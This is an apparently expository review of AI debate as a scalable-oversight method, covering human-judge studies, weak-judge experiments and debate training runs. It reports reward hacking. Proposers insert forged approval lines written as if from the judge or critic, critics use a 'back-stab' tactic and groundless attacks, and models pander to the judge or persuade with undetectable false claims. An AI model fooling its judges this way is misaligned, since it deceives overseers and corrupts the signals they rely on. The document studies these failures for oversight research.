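Khan and colleagues tested this with an AI judge. The judge's accuracy dropped when the debaters could argue but not quote. It was higher when they could only quote than when they could do both, so their arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. The researchers kept the arguments anyway because people find a bare list of quotations hard to read.

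In both successful experiments, an automatic check settled the facts underlying the dispute. This matches the theory quite well, since the theory also requires that the judge be able to check the final step. But it limits what we can infer from the 84% and 88% about other questions. Khan and colleagues point out that a stronger model may know things that it can't back up with any quotable source. Their debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they could read the story. A model that reasons better than its judge could mislead the judge in ways that no quotation exposes.

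### Claims people already have views on

The science fiction stories were also convenient because judges had no prior opinions about them. In 91% of Michael's debates, the judge's initial confidence was within five percentage points of 50%, which almost completely rules out belief bias.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people do have opinions, COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge 121 factual claims that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with relevant sources to cite, and the judge could ask questions over three rounds. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after the exchange.

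| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both the sceptics and the mainstream judges by about seven points. Consultancy, in which judges hear only one side, also raised the sceptics' accuracy by five points. Their final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate, but that gap could easily be chance (p = 0.2). The mainstream judges became less accurate after consultancy, which gave debate a 15-point advantage for that group.

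People with mainstream views could still misjudge the claims. For example, a broadly correct belief that masks work might lead someone to start out rejecting the true claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

When a lone consultant argued for a falsehood and the judge had started with the right answer, the judge gave up that answer half the time. Judges were better at keeping right answers when a rival was present. Mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

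Debate mostly protected judges from new errors, but it did less to correct old ones, especially those they held firmly. After a debate, judges corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers they had initially held with low confidence, but only a third of those they had been more than 70% sure of. Consultancy corrected 42% of the confident mistakes, though the difference from debate was not significant. The judges' reluctance to give up confident mistakes looks a lot like the stubbornness that Irving and colleagues worried about.

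### Correcting beliefs without a source to check

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a larger study with 507 human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 debated from its own knowledge, without privileged text or verified quotations, and the researchers told the judges not to look anything up.

The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, exascale computing and 3D-printed organs. Each participant first chose which of two general statements was true, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't. About half chose wrong. All participants then chose between two more specific statements. In the supersonic example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then dropped the idea as unworkable.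 They chose again after the debate. Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates couldn't affect their answers.

Among the 92 people who judged the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028, corrected for multiple comparisons). Nineteen people switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Accuracy among the 80 people in the consultancy group showed no real change (51.3% to 48.8%).

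The rise in the debate group's accuracy is evidence that people can change their minds in the right direction. However, with 92 judges, the final accuracy of 57.6% is not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The small difference between the two groups' final accuracies could be due to chance.

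People who began with the wrong general belief improved the most, from 20.0% to 44.4% accuracy. But this group was still wrong more often than right in every version of the experiment, with accuracy never above 48%.

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a related one. For example, someone who had read the debate about American policy might be asked whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate had corrected readers' underlying belief about supersonic aircraft, they should have answered the related question correctly more often.

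Accuracy went from 50.6% on the first question to 58.4% on the related one. People may carry the correction over to related questions, but this experiment doesn't establish that they do. The final accuracy was not significantly different from chance (p = 1.0 after statistical correction), and its margin of error runs from 49% to 67%. Carro and colleagues describe the benefit as transferring because the final accuracy is close to the 57.6% in the main experiment, but the comparison between the two experiments is too imprecise to support that. It is compatible with a difference of 13 to 15 points in either direction.

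### Votes, discussion and confidence

Carro and colleagues also tested some of the remedies from 2018. They put people who had separately judged the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority answer. In a second version, they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. Other participants talked to each other in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator, or joined a written discussion with two AI models that argued for opposite answers.

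| How the group decided | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |
| People discussing | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person and two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Both voting methods significantly improved accuracy (p = .028 for each), and the weighted vote was the most accurate method with human judges. But the vote itself seems to have added only a few percentage points, since individual judges in the main debate experiment and the human discussion groups were already right about 61% of the time after the debate.

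Voting works best when people make different mistakes, because a group that shares a misconception will mostly vote for it. When most of a group started with the wrong general belief, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time after the debate. Weighting votes by confidence raised this to 44.4%.

Discussion made the human groups more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. In consultancy, confidence rose from 57 to 73, the largest increase among people judging alone, while accuracy fell slightly.

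Confidence after a debate is more informative. Carro and colleagues looked at how accurate verdicts would be if an overseer kept only those that judges felt sure of. Without a cut-off, 61.3% of verdicts were right. This rose to 74.0% for verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, and to 75.0% for those at 85 or more, but only about a quarter of verdicts met the higher cut-off.

Khan's trained judges did much better on the same kind of test. When the researchers discarded debate verdicts below 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right. Filtering by confidence is a workable version of the fourth remedy, in which the overseer learns when not to rely on the judge. In Carro's setting, however, a quarter of confident verdicts would still be wrong, which is too many for a training signal if a model can learn which mistakes judges make confidently.

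Judges' final accuracy was 84 to 88% in experiments with verified quotations from a story they couldn't see, 70% with cited sources, and 58% with neither. The experiments used different questions, different debaters and very different judges, so comparing them can't show that checkable evidence caused the difference. But the pattern is what one would expect if people need evidence they can check and a rival's objection isn't enough by itself.

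### A persuasive model with no rival

All the AI debaters in these experiments except Claude Opus 4.5 were released by 2024. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive newer models are. In four experiments, nearly 7,000 people had text conversations with AI models or human persuaders. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a professional fundraising firm.

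On British policy questions, the elite debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further. The debaters had chosen their own topics, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. They were still less persuasive than the AI after another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

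The models' advantage came from saying more. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The models made roughly 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they were slowed down and held to human length, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

More worryingly for anyone relying on human judges, people could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned model could use such skills on the people auditing it.

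These conversations don't test debate, because each had only one persuader and no second model to point out false claims. Most were about policies, where the researchers measured a change of opinion and there was no right answer. The setting is closest to consultancy, and it shows how badly a person can do there against a current model. Since the judge won't notice the falsehoods alone, a good rival is more valuable, and it matters more if the rival misses them or explains them poorly.

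Volume also matters in debate. Khan and colleagues capped the whole debate at 900 words, and Carro and colleagues allowed 100 words per turn. Those limits remove most of what made the models in Hackenburg's experiments so persuasive. Without the limits, a rival could match its opponent's speed, but the judge would then have twice as many claims to weigh with no more time or attention.

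## When debate helps a weaker AI judge

People are slow and expensive judges, so researchers often test debate with a weaker AI model in their place. For *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues made about five million calls to AI models to compare debate with other formats on nine sets of questions. Collecting human verdicts on that scale would be impractical. Using AI judges also lets researchers choose how much weaker the judge is than the debaters.

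The weak model stands in for a person supervising an AI that knows more or reasons better, but each may miss objections that the other would see. In the October 2026 study with 507 people, human judges corrected some of their mistakes after a debate, but weaker AI judges did not. AI judges also often favour an answer because of where it appears, and Kenton and colleagues found that they did so more in debates than in other formats. Experiments with AI judges can therefore show which formats help a given judge, and why, but not how often people would accept a false answer.

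None of the experiments below trains the debaters.

### Hidden passages and visible problems

The debaters in the 2024 study were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones, all far behind the models of 2026. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and the debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds. On three of the question sets, only the debaters could read the passage that contained the answer, and software checked their quotations, as in Khan's experiments. On the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so the debaters' only possible advantage was ability.

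Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the lone consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is more informative.

| Judge | Debate against answering alone, passage hidden from the judge | Debate against answering alone, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
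| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

Even on tasks where the passage was normally hidden, every judge did best when it could read the passage. Debate seems to have helped there mostly by showing the judge text it lacked. When nothing was hidden, the judge gained little or nothing from hearing two stronger models argue.

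Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at the runs in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen, which is closer to real training. On the text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, the model's own choice was right 84% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 84% while accepting every wrong answer. The real judges came close to this, because they were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they rejected far more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones, so their overall accuracy was no higher than in consultancy, and often lower. Debate can still give the better training signal if rewarding a wrong answer does more harm than withholding a reward from a right one.

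Changing the format made little difference. Judges did about as well after one round as after three, and about as well when debaters submitted their first draft as when they chose the most persuasive of four. Kenton and colleagues call both results mildly discouraging, because in theory longer debates should settle harder questions, and picking the most persuasive draft is a crude imitation of training. They suspect that the models were bad at judging, since developers train them to answer questions and rarely to weigh two sides of a dispute.

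### How far behind the judge can be

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well debate works as the gap in ability between debaters and judge widens. They used 13 models as debaters and judges, with 20 questions from each of four datasets. The debaters argued for assigned sides over three rounds. If a question had a source article, the judge never saw it.

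Each model received one rating as a judge and another as a debater, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the judge's rating is J and the debaters' rating is D, the judge should reach the right verdict with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400)).

A judge with the same rating as the debaters would be right 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points above them would be right 91% of the time. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

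Models with more general ability were better judges on three of the four datasets, but they were no better at getting false answers accepted. This makes sense if a more capable model argues both sides better and the two improvements cancel out. On the fourth dataset, ratings for both skills changed little with general ability.

Engels and colleagues fitted lines to these results and estimate a 51.7% chance of success when the debaters are 400 points above the judge in general ability. The estimate allows for intermediate steps, in which the judge supervises a slightly stronger model that then supervises the next one. The estimate falls towards 50% as the gap grows, which is what a judge would get by tossing a coin.

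This projection goes well beyond the data. The strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart, so no judge in the experiment faced a 400-point gap. If stronger debaters are no harder to judge, the low figure mainly reflects how little any debate helps a weak judge.

### A critic that knows better than the judge

Some judges gain from debate even when nothing is hidden from them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated which ones, using 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule and produce exactly the right grid.

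A proposer writes a solution, and a critic reads it and decides whether to agree. Both then argue for their positions, and a weaker judge rules on whether the solution is correct. No model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, and the proposer and critic can both win. This makes the format fairer to consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution alone. The format also differs from the zero-sum game of 2018, because the critic gains nothing by defeating a correct solution.

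Elasky and colleagues score the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that accepts every solution can still have high plain accuracy. If 74% of the solutions are correct, that judge is 74% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 42 out of 100.

The last two columns below show how often the judge worked through the problem for itself, in a sample of transcripts where it reached the right verdict.

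| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
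| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Plain accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points in the three pairings with clear gains. Judges in those pairings accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones.

In the three successful pairings, the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could when the judge saw only the solution. In the two that failed, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. The critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that difference doesn't explain why some succeeded and others failed.

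The judges also behaved differently in the two unsuccessful pairings, where they checked much less once a critic had spoken. They tended to summarise the disagreement and treat the critic's claims as testimony, even though they could have tested them.

A rerun with a stronger judge supports the first part of this explanation. On the programming problems, the smaller Qwen judge scored 69 with consultancy and 83 with debate. Elasky and colleagues then gave the same transcripts to a judge as large as the debaters, which scored 81 with consultancy and 84 with debate. The gain from debate fell from 14 points to 3 because the stronger judge already did well with consultancy. Simplifying the smaller judge's instructions also raised its consultancy score and cut its gain to 7 points. The team considers 7 points the more reliable estimate for that pairing.

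Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with or without the rebuttals 94 to 99% of the time. The gain also did not come just from using more computation. On the programming problems, a second consultant arguing for its own solution made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

The explanation is based on the same five pairings it explains, so it still needs testing on others. The better critic always appeared with the more diligent judge, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Every judge also came from the same model family as its critic, and might have been more likely to trust or misunderstand objections from a critic in a different family.

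Consultancy also remains a doubtful baseline for debate. When the team later added mathematics problems, the judge gpt-oss-20B scored 75 with debate, 68 with consultancy, and 75 when it saw only the proposed solution. The proposer's defence had misled the judge, and adding a critic only brought the score back to 75.

### Keeping only the winning arguments

Before paying for a training run, researchers can get a rough idea of what rewarding the winner would do by generating many arguments and keeping the ones the judge likes best. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, did this in 2026 on 28 problems that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved less than 60% of the time. They included programming problems, puzzles from the first ARC-AGI set, and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. The method works as follows:

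1. Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique.
2. A weaker judge reads each combination and gives a probability that the proposer wins.
3. To imitate a proposer trained to win, the researchers draw n of the 50 solutions at random, allowing repeats, and keep the one with the best chance of winning.
4. To imitate a critic trained to win, they do the same with the critiques and keep the one that hurts the proposer most.
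5. They check whether the solution they kept is actually correct.

Each solution has a 2% chance of being kept when n = 1, but the judge's favourite has an 18% chance when n = 10. Increasing n therefore selects more strongly for solutions the judge favours, without training any model. It also takes more than 50,000 model calls per problem and costs about $500.

In step 5, Arcadia Alignment measured whether pressure to win makes the proposer's own answers better, which is the purpose of training. The earlier experiments didn't measure this, and Kenton and colleagues looked at whether the judge picked the right side.

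On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them more likely to win but less likely to be correct, an effect called judge hacking. Adding a critique counteracted this and made the selected solutions more accurate. On the puzzles, selection improved accuracy even without a critic.

Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques had no measurable advantage over using an ordinary one. If that held in training, developers could train only the proposer, without self-play, and leave the critic as it is. But the estimates become noisier as the selection gets stricter, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The proposer may also have faced too little pressure to find ways around an ordinary critic. Arcadia Alignment treats the question as open.

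Rebuttals improved accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on the Lean proofs. Giving the proposer extra thinking time equal to the length of the debate worked less well than debate on the problems and puzzles, but better on the proofs.

Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, and the difference may come from the quality of the critiques. To save money, Arcadia Alignment switched off Sonnet's private reasoning, so the critic often reported several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. Such critiques give a proposer more to correct. The judge also trusted critics less after they had been wrong, even when they ended up being right.

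Training could teach a model a trick that works on the judge in every problem. This method can't reveal such a trick, because it selects separately for each problem.

### Arguing against one's own view

Most experiments on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie assign one model a wrong answer to defend, but a model that believes that answer isn't lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied belief directly in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer.

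Researchers asked four models for their view on each question five times, then reworded the question to see whether the view changed. All four models kept their views on 145 questions. The models then debated one another, arguing both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the view they already held, even though their arguments for the opposite view seemed better. GPT-5-chat compared each model's arguments for and against that model's own view, without knowing which were which. It rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant, and they tended to include more evidence.

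Carro and colleagues think the first result supports the idea that lying is harder. They suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people.

The judge's own opinions could explain both results more simply. Haiku chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. If Haiku shared the debaters' moral views, as similarly trained models might, a debater arguing for its own view would usually be defending a position the judge already held, and could win without the better argument. The study can't rule this out, and without right answers it can't show whether the verdicts were accurate, so it offers only weak support for the 2018 claim.

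The models also tried to please the judge. When Carro and colleagues described a judge who disagreed with a model's view and let the model choose a side, the model often switched to the judge's side, even when it expected to face an opponent. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six match-ups.

### Letting the models settle it themselves

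If a weak judge can't follow a dispute between stronger models, perhaps the models should try to resolve it first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed a method for this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two models that have given different answers read each other's arguments and look for the crux, the premise or step they disagree on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge reads the exchange.

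The test used 620 graduate-level and expert questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| What the judge had to go on | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| A debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
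| Separate arguments from both models | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

For these judges, debate did no better than picking one of the two answers at random. They judged more accurately when the models wrote their arguments separately, without replying to each other.

The results for cooperation should be read with caution, though. The stronger model in each pair was right on 64.6% of the questions on average, so a judge who always believed it would have beaten disagreement resolution. With GPT-4o-mini judging, the models still disagreed at the end of only 12 of 619 exchanges, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of the other 607. The judge therefore rarely received the isolated crux that the method is supposed to produce, and its accuracy depended almost entirely on how often the two stronger models came to agree on the right answer.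 Jiang and colleagues call the cases where they agreed on a wrong answer "agreement traps".

The best defense of debate is that this experiment leaves out deception, the problem debate is meant to solve. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly looking for the answer, and say that either method would be vulnerable to a dishonest one. But disagreement resolution is more vulnerable, because a deceptive model only has to persuade its partner, and the judge almost always accepts an answer both experts agree on. In a debate, the deceptive model still faces a rival that is rewarded for contradicting it in front of the judge. Irving and colleagues rejected shared rewards in 2018 for a similar reason.

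That reply is a better defense of debate's purpose than of its performance. An opponent's objection helps only if the judge can tell which side is right, and these judges couldn't. Stronger judges did better: with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, cooperation led debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 points for the stronger ones. Cooperation looks like a good way to pool the knowledge of honest models, but debate needs a judge who can learn from a disagreement.

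### When a reply carries usable information

A critic can inform the judge both by choosing to object and by what the objection says.

The choice to object is informative only if the critic objects more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose 26% of a proposer's answers are wrong, and the critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. An objection then raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 26% to 74%, even if the judge doesn't understand the objection. If the critic always objects, the chance stays at 26%.

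This may be why Elasky and colleagues found that one message was enough. Their critic was free to agree, and in the successful pairings the judges' scores were within three points of the critic's. But a judge who relies on the critic's choice also inherits its mistakes. In later figures from the same team, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's hit rate fell from 88% when the critic was right to 47% when it was wrong, although the problems the critic got wrong were probably harder. A deceptive critic could exploit that trust. And a critic rewarded only when the proposer loses has an incentive to object to everything, which would make its choice to object uninformative.

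The judge then has to rely on the objection's content, as it does whenever researchers assign the sides. Kenton and colleagues reviewed 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge itself had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. Half of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had chosen the reading that suited its answer.

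Letting the judge check a few facts can lead it to accept more false answers. In a small 2026 experiment, Llama models debated questions about invented countries that the judge knew nothing about. The judge could check facts by asking yes-or-no questions of another model that had the full description. A 70-billion-parameter judge accepted the false answer in 1.9% of debates with no checks, 9.4% with two checks and 5.3% with five. In a smaller set of 39 debates with 20 checks each, the judge made no mistakes.

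Some of the errors came from the checking itself. The judge once asked whether the text said that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether there was a dispute, so the answer was "no" and the honest debater lost credibility. In other cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater more. A weaker judge did this more often. Checking a claim helps only if the answer to the question depends on it, so a judge with just a few checks has to work out which claims affect the answer.

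## What models learn when trained to win debates

During training, debaters try thousands of times to persuade the same judge, and the algorithm reinforces whatever works. If sound objections work best, training should make critics better at stopping false arguments. If capital letters and false accusations work just as well, critics may learn to use those instead, and the judge will learn little about the answer from their critiques. Only training runs can show which happens.

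### The first training runs

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training versions of Claude 2 to debate. The questions were about passages from QuALITY, the collection also used in the human experiments, and the judge couldn't see the passages. Two copies of the model argued for different answers. Neither saw the other's argument, because earlier models at Anthropic had struggled to engage with an opponent. Each copy's reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred its answer.

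Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers. After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But stronger debaters didn't clearly make the same judge more accurate, so most of the gain probably came from training the judge.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 debaters with 8 billion parameters while keeping the judge fixed. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts. Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67% and the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training also made consultants, which argue without an opponent, more persuasive, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

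After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while consultants repeated themselves more and seemed to quote less. Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, which was not used in training, judge the speeches. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained against.

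Most of the benefit of debate came from giving the judge both sides to compare, and the debaters' replies to each other added little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time after reading speeches by two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches.

In both studies, the researchers chose which answer each debater had to defend, so the models couldn't learn to give better answers.

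### Better answers and dishonest critiques

A 2026 experiment on competition mathematics let the model choose its own answer. A proposer wrote a solution and a critic assessed it, with copies of the open model Qwen3-30B in both roles. The judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers compared four ways of training:

1. The proposer earns a reward when its answer matches the known right answer.
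2. The judge reads only the proposer's solution, as in consultancy.
3. The judge reads the solution and a critique.
4. The judge reads the solution, a critique, the proposer's rebuttal and a final message from the critic.

With the Llama judge, the proposer's accuracy on new problems rose under all four methods. As the researchers expected, the first method did best and the second did worst, with both kinds of debate in between. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, the methods gave similar results. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

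Meanwhile, the critic learned to attack every solution, right or wrong. It used harsh, emotive language to call complete solutions inadequate. In the longer debates, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in the final message, when the proposer could no longer reply. The researchers called this the "back-stab" strategy.

The Llama judge became much less accurate after the first 50 steps of training with the longer debates, mainly because it rejected far more correct answers. The Qwen judge also rejected more correct answers, but the increase was slower and smaller.

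The researchers blamed the debate rules. The critic gained only when the judge rejected the solution, so it had no incentive to admit that a solution was right, and it always had the last word. They suggested heavily penalizing any critique that the proposer could show to be groundless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They didn't know whether such changes would be enough or whether critics would find a subtler trick after each one.

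These results are tentative. The main plots come from a single random seed, so they don't show how much the gaps between methods would vary across repeated runs. The researchers also put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for consultancy, and they didn't test a critic that stays fixed while the proposer trains.

### Training against a judge with no critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar experiment with stronger models and harder problems, like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The debater was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The debater started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a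 stronger one.

Each debate had four steps:

1. The proposer reasons in private and then writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the proposer's final answer is right.
4. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes favoured the proposer, its reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. One model played both roles and learned from both. The team used the correct answers to measure progress but not to set rewards, except in a comparison run that rewarded the proposer for matching them.

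| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Using the unrounded figures, debate recovered this share of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

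The 45% is imprecise because both differences are small. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the share would be 23%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that the estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

More importantly, after peaking, accuracy fell without a critic even as the reward kept rising, but stayed near its peak with one. A developer who relies on a judge because nobody has the right answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so can't stop training then.

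When trained without a critic, the proposer began adding comments to its solutions that were written as if they came from the judge, or from a critic that had found no mistakes. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Over the same training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

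One of these solutions answers a puzzle in which a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever she has time. She has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 could also arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it before lunch. The judge accepted the proposer's solution, which also included the claim "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob, the critic, took no part in that run.

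Tricks like this spread easily because they work on any problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the proposer's reward rose faster during training, but it solved fewer new problems. Adding more judges may not help much either. In another 2026 experiment, a model trained against its own verdicts on school mathematics problems. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%, and a strict panel of three judges still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

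Kenton and colleagues also tried remedies without a critic. When the judge was asked to choose the better of two solutions, the proposer learned to hack the judge faster. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and it still learned to fool the judge.

### Measuring whether the judge still follows the truth

To detect judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. A value of 1 means that the judge is always right, and 0 means that its verdicts have no relation to the truth. Let a be the number of right answers it accepts, b the wrong answers it accepts, c the right answers it rejects and d the wrong answers it rejects. The correlation is then

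(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)).

It falls whichever side is fooling the judge. An invented example with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones illustrates this.

| Judge | Right answers it accepts | Wrong answers it accepts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.69 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.20 |
| Fooled by the critic | 35 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 0.38 |

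In the one-speaker runs, the correlation fell steadily. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer.

Kenton and colleagues also looked for the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared in 2018, in which honest debaters lose the ability to attack lies. They matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier or later in training. The proposer improved for about the first 40% of the run and the critic for about the first 25%. Each then roughly levelled off, with no clear cycle.

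### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depended on limiting the critique's length. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising any critique over the limit, and limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked about equally well. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning.

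In its post about the study, the team attributes the critic's advantage to going second. The proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any attack, and the critic can then read that solution and tailor its attack to it.

Some critiques were useful even within 100 words. In one problem, the proposer had to find the minimum of an expression and based its answer on a value that the variables could never reach. The critic pointed this out, and the judge worked through the algebra, agreed and rejected the answer. On a logarithm problem, the critic invented a contradiction in a correct solution, but the judge checked the objection and rejected it.

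But the critic had also learned to quibble, for example by complaining that a problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex. Quibbling sometimes won a few of the judge's votes, but rarely a majority. The critic conceded often at the start of training and hardly ever by the end. Its default instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but it became just as adversarial as a critic instructed to attack. It also used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

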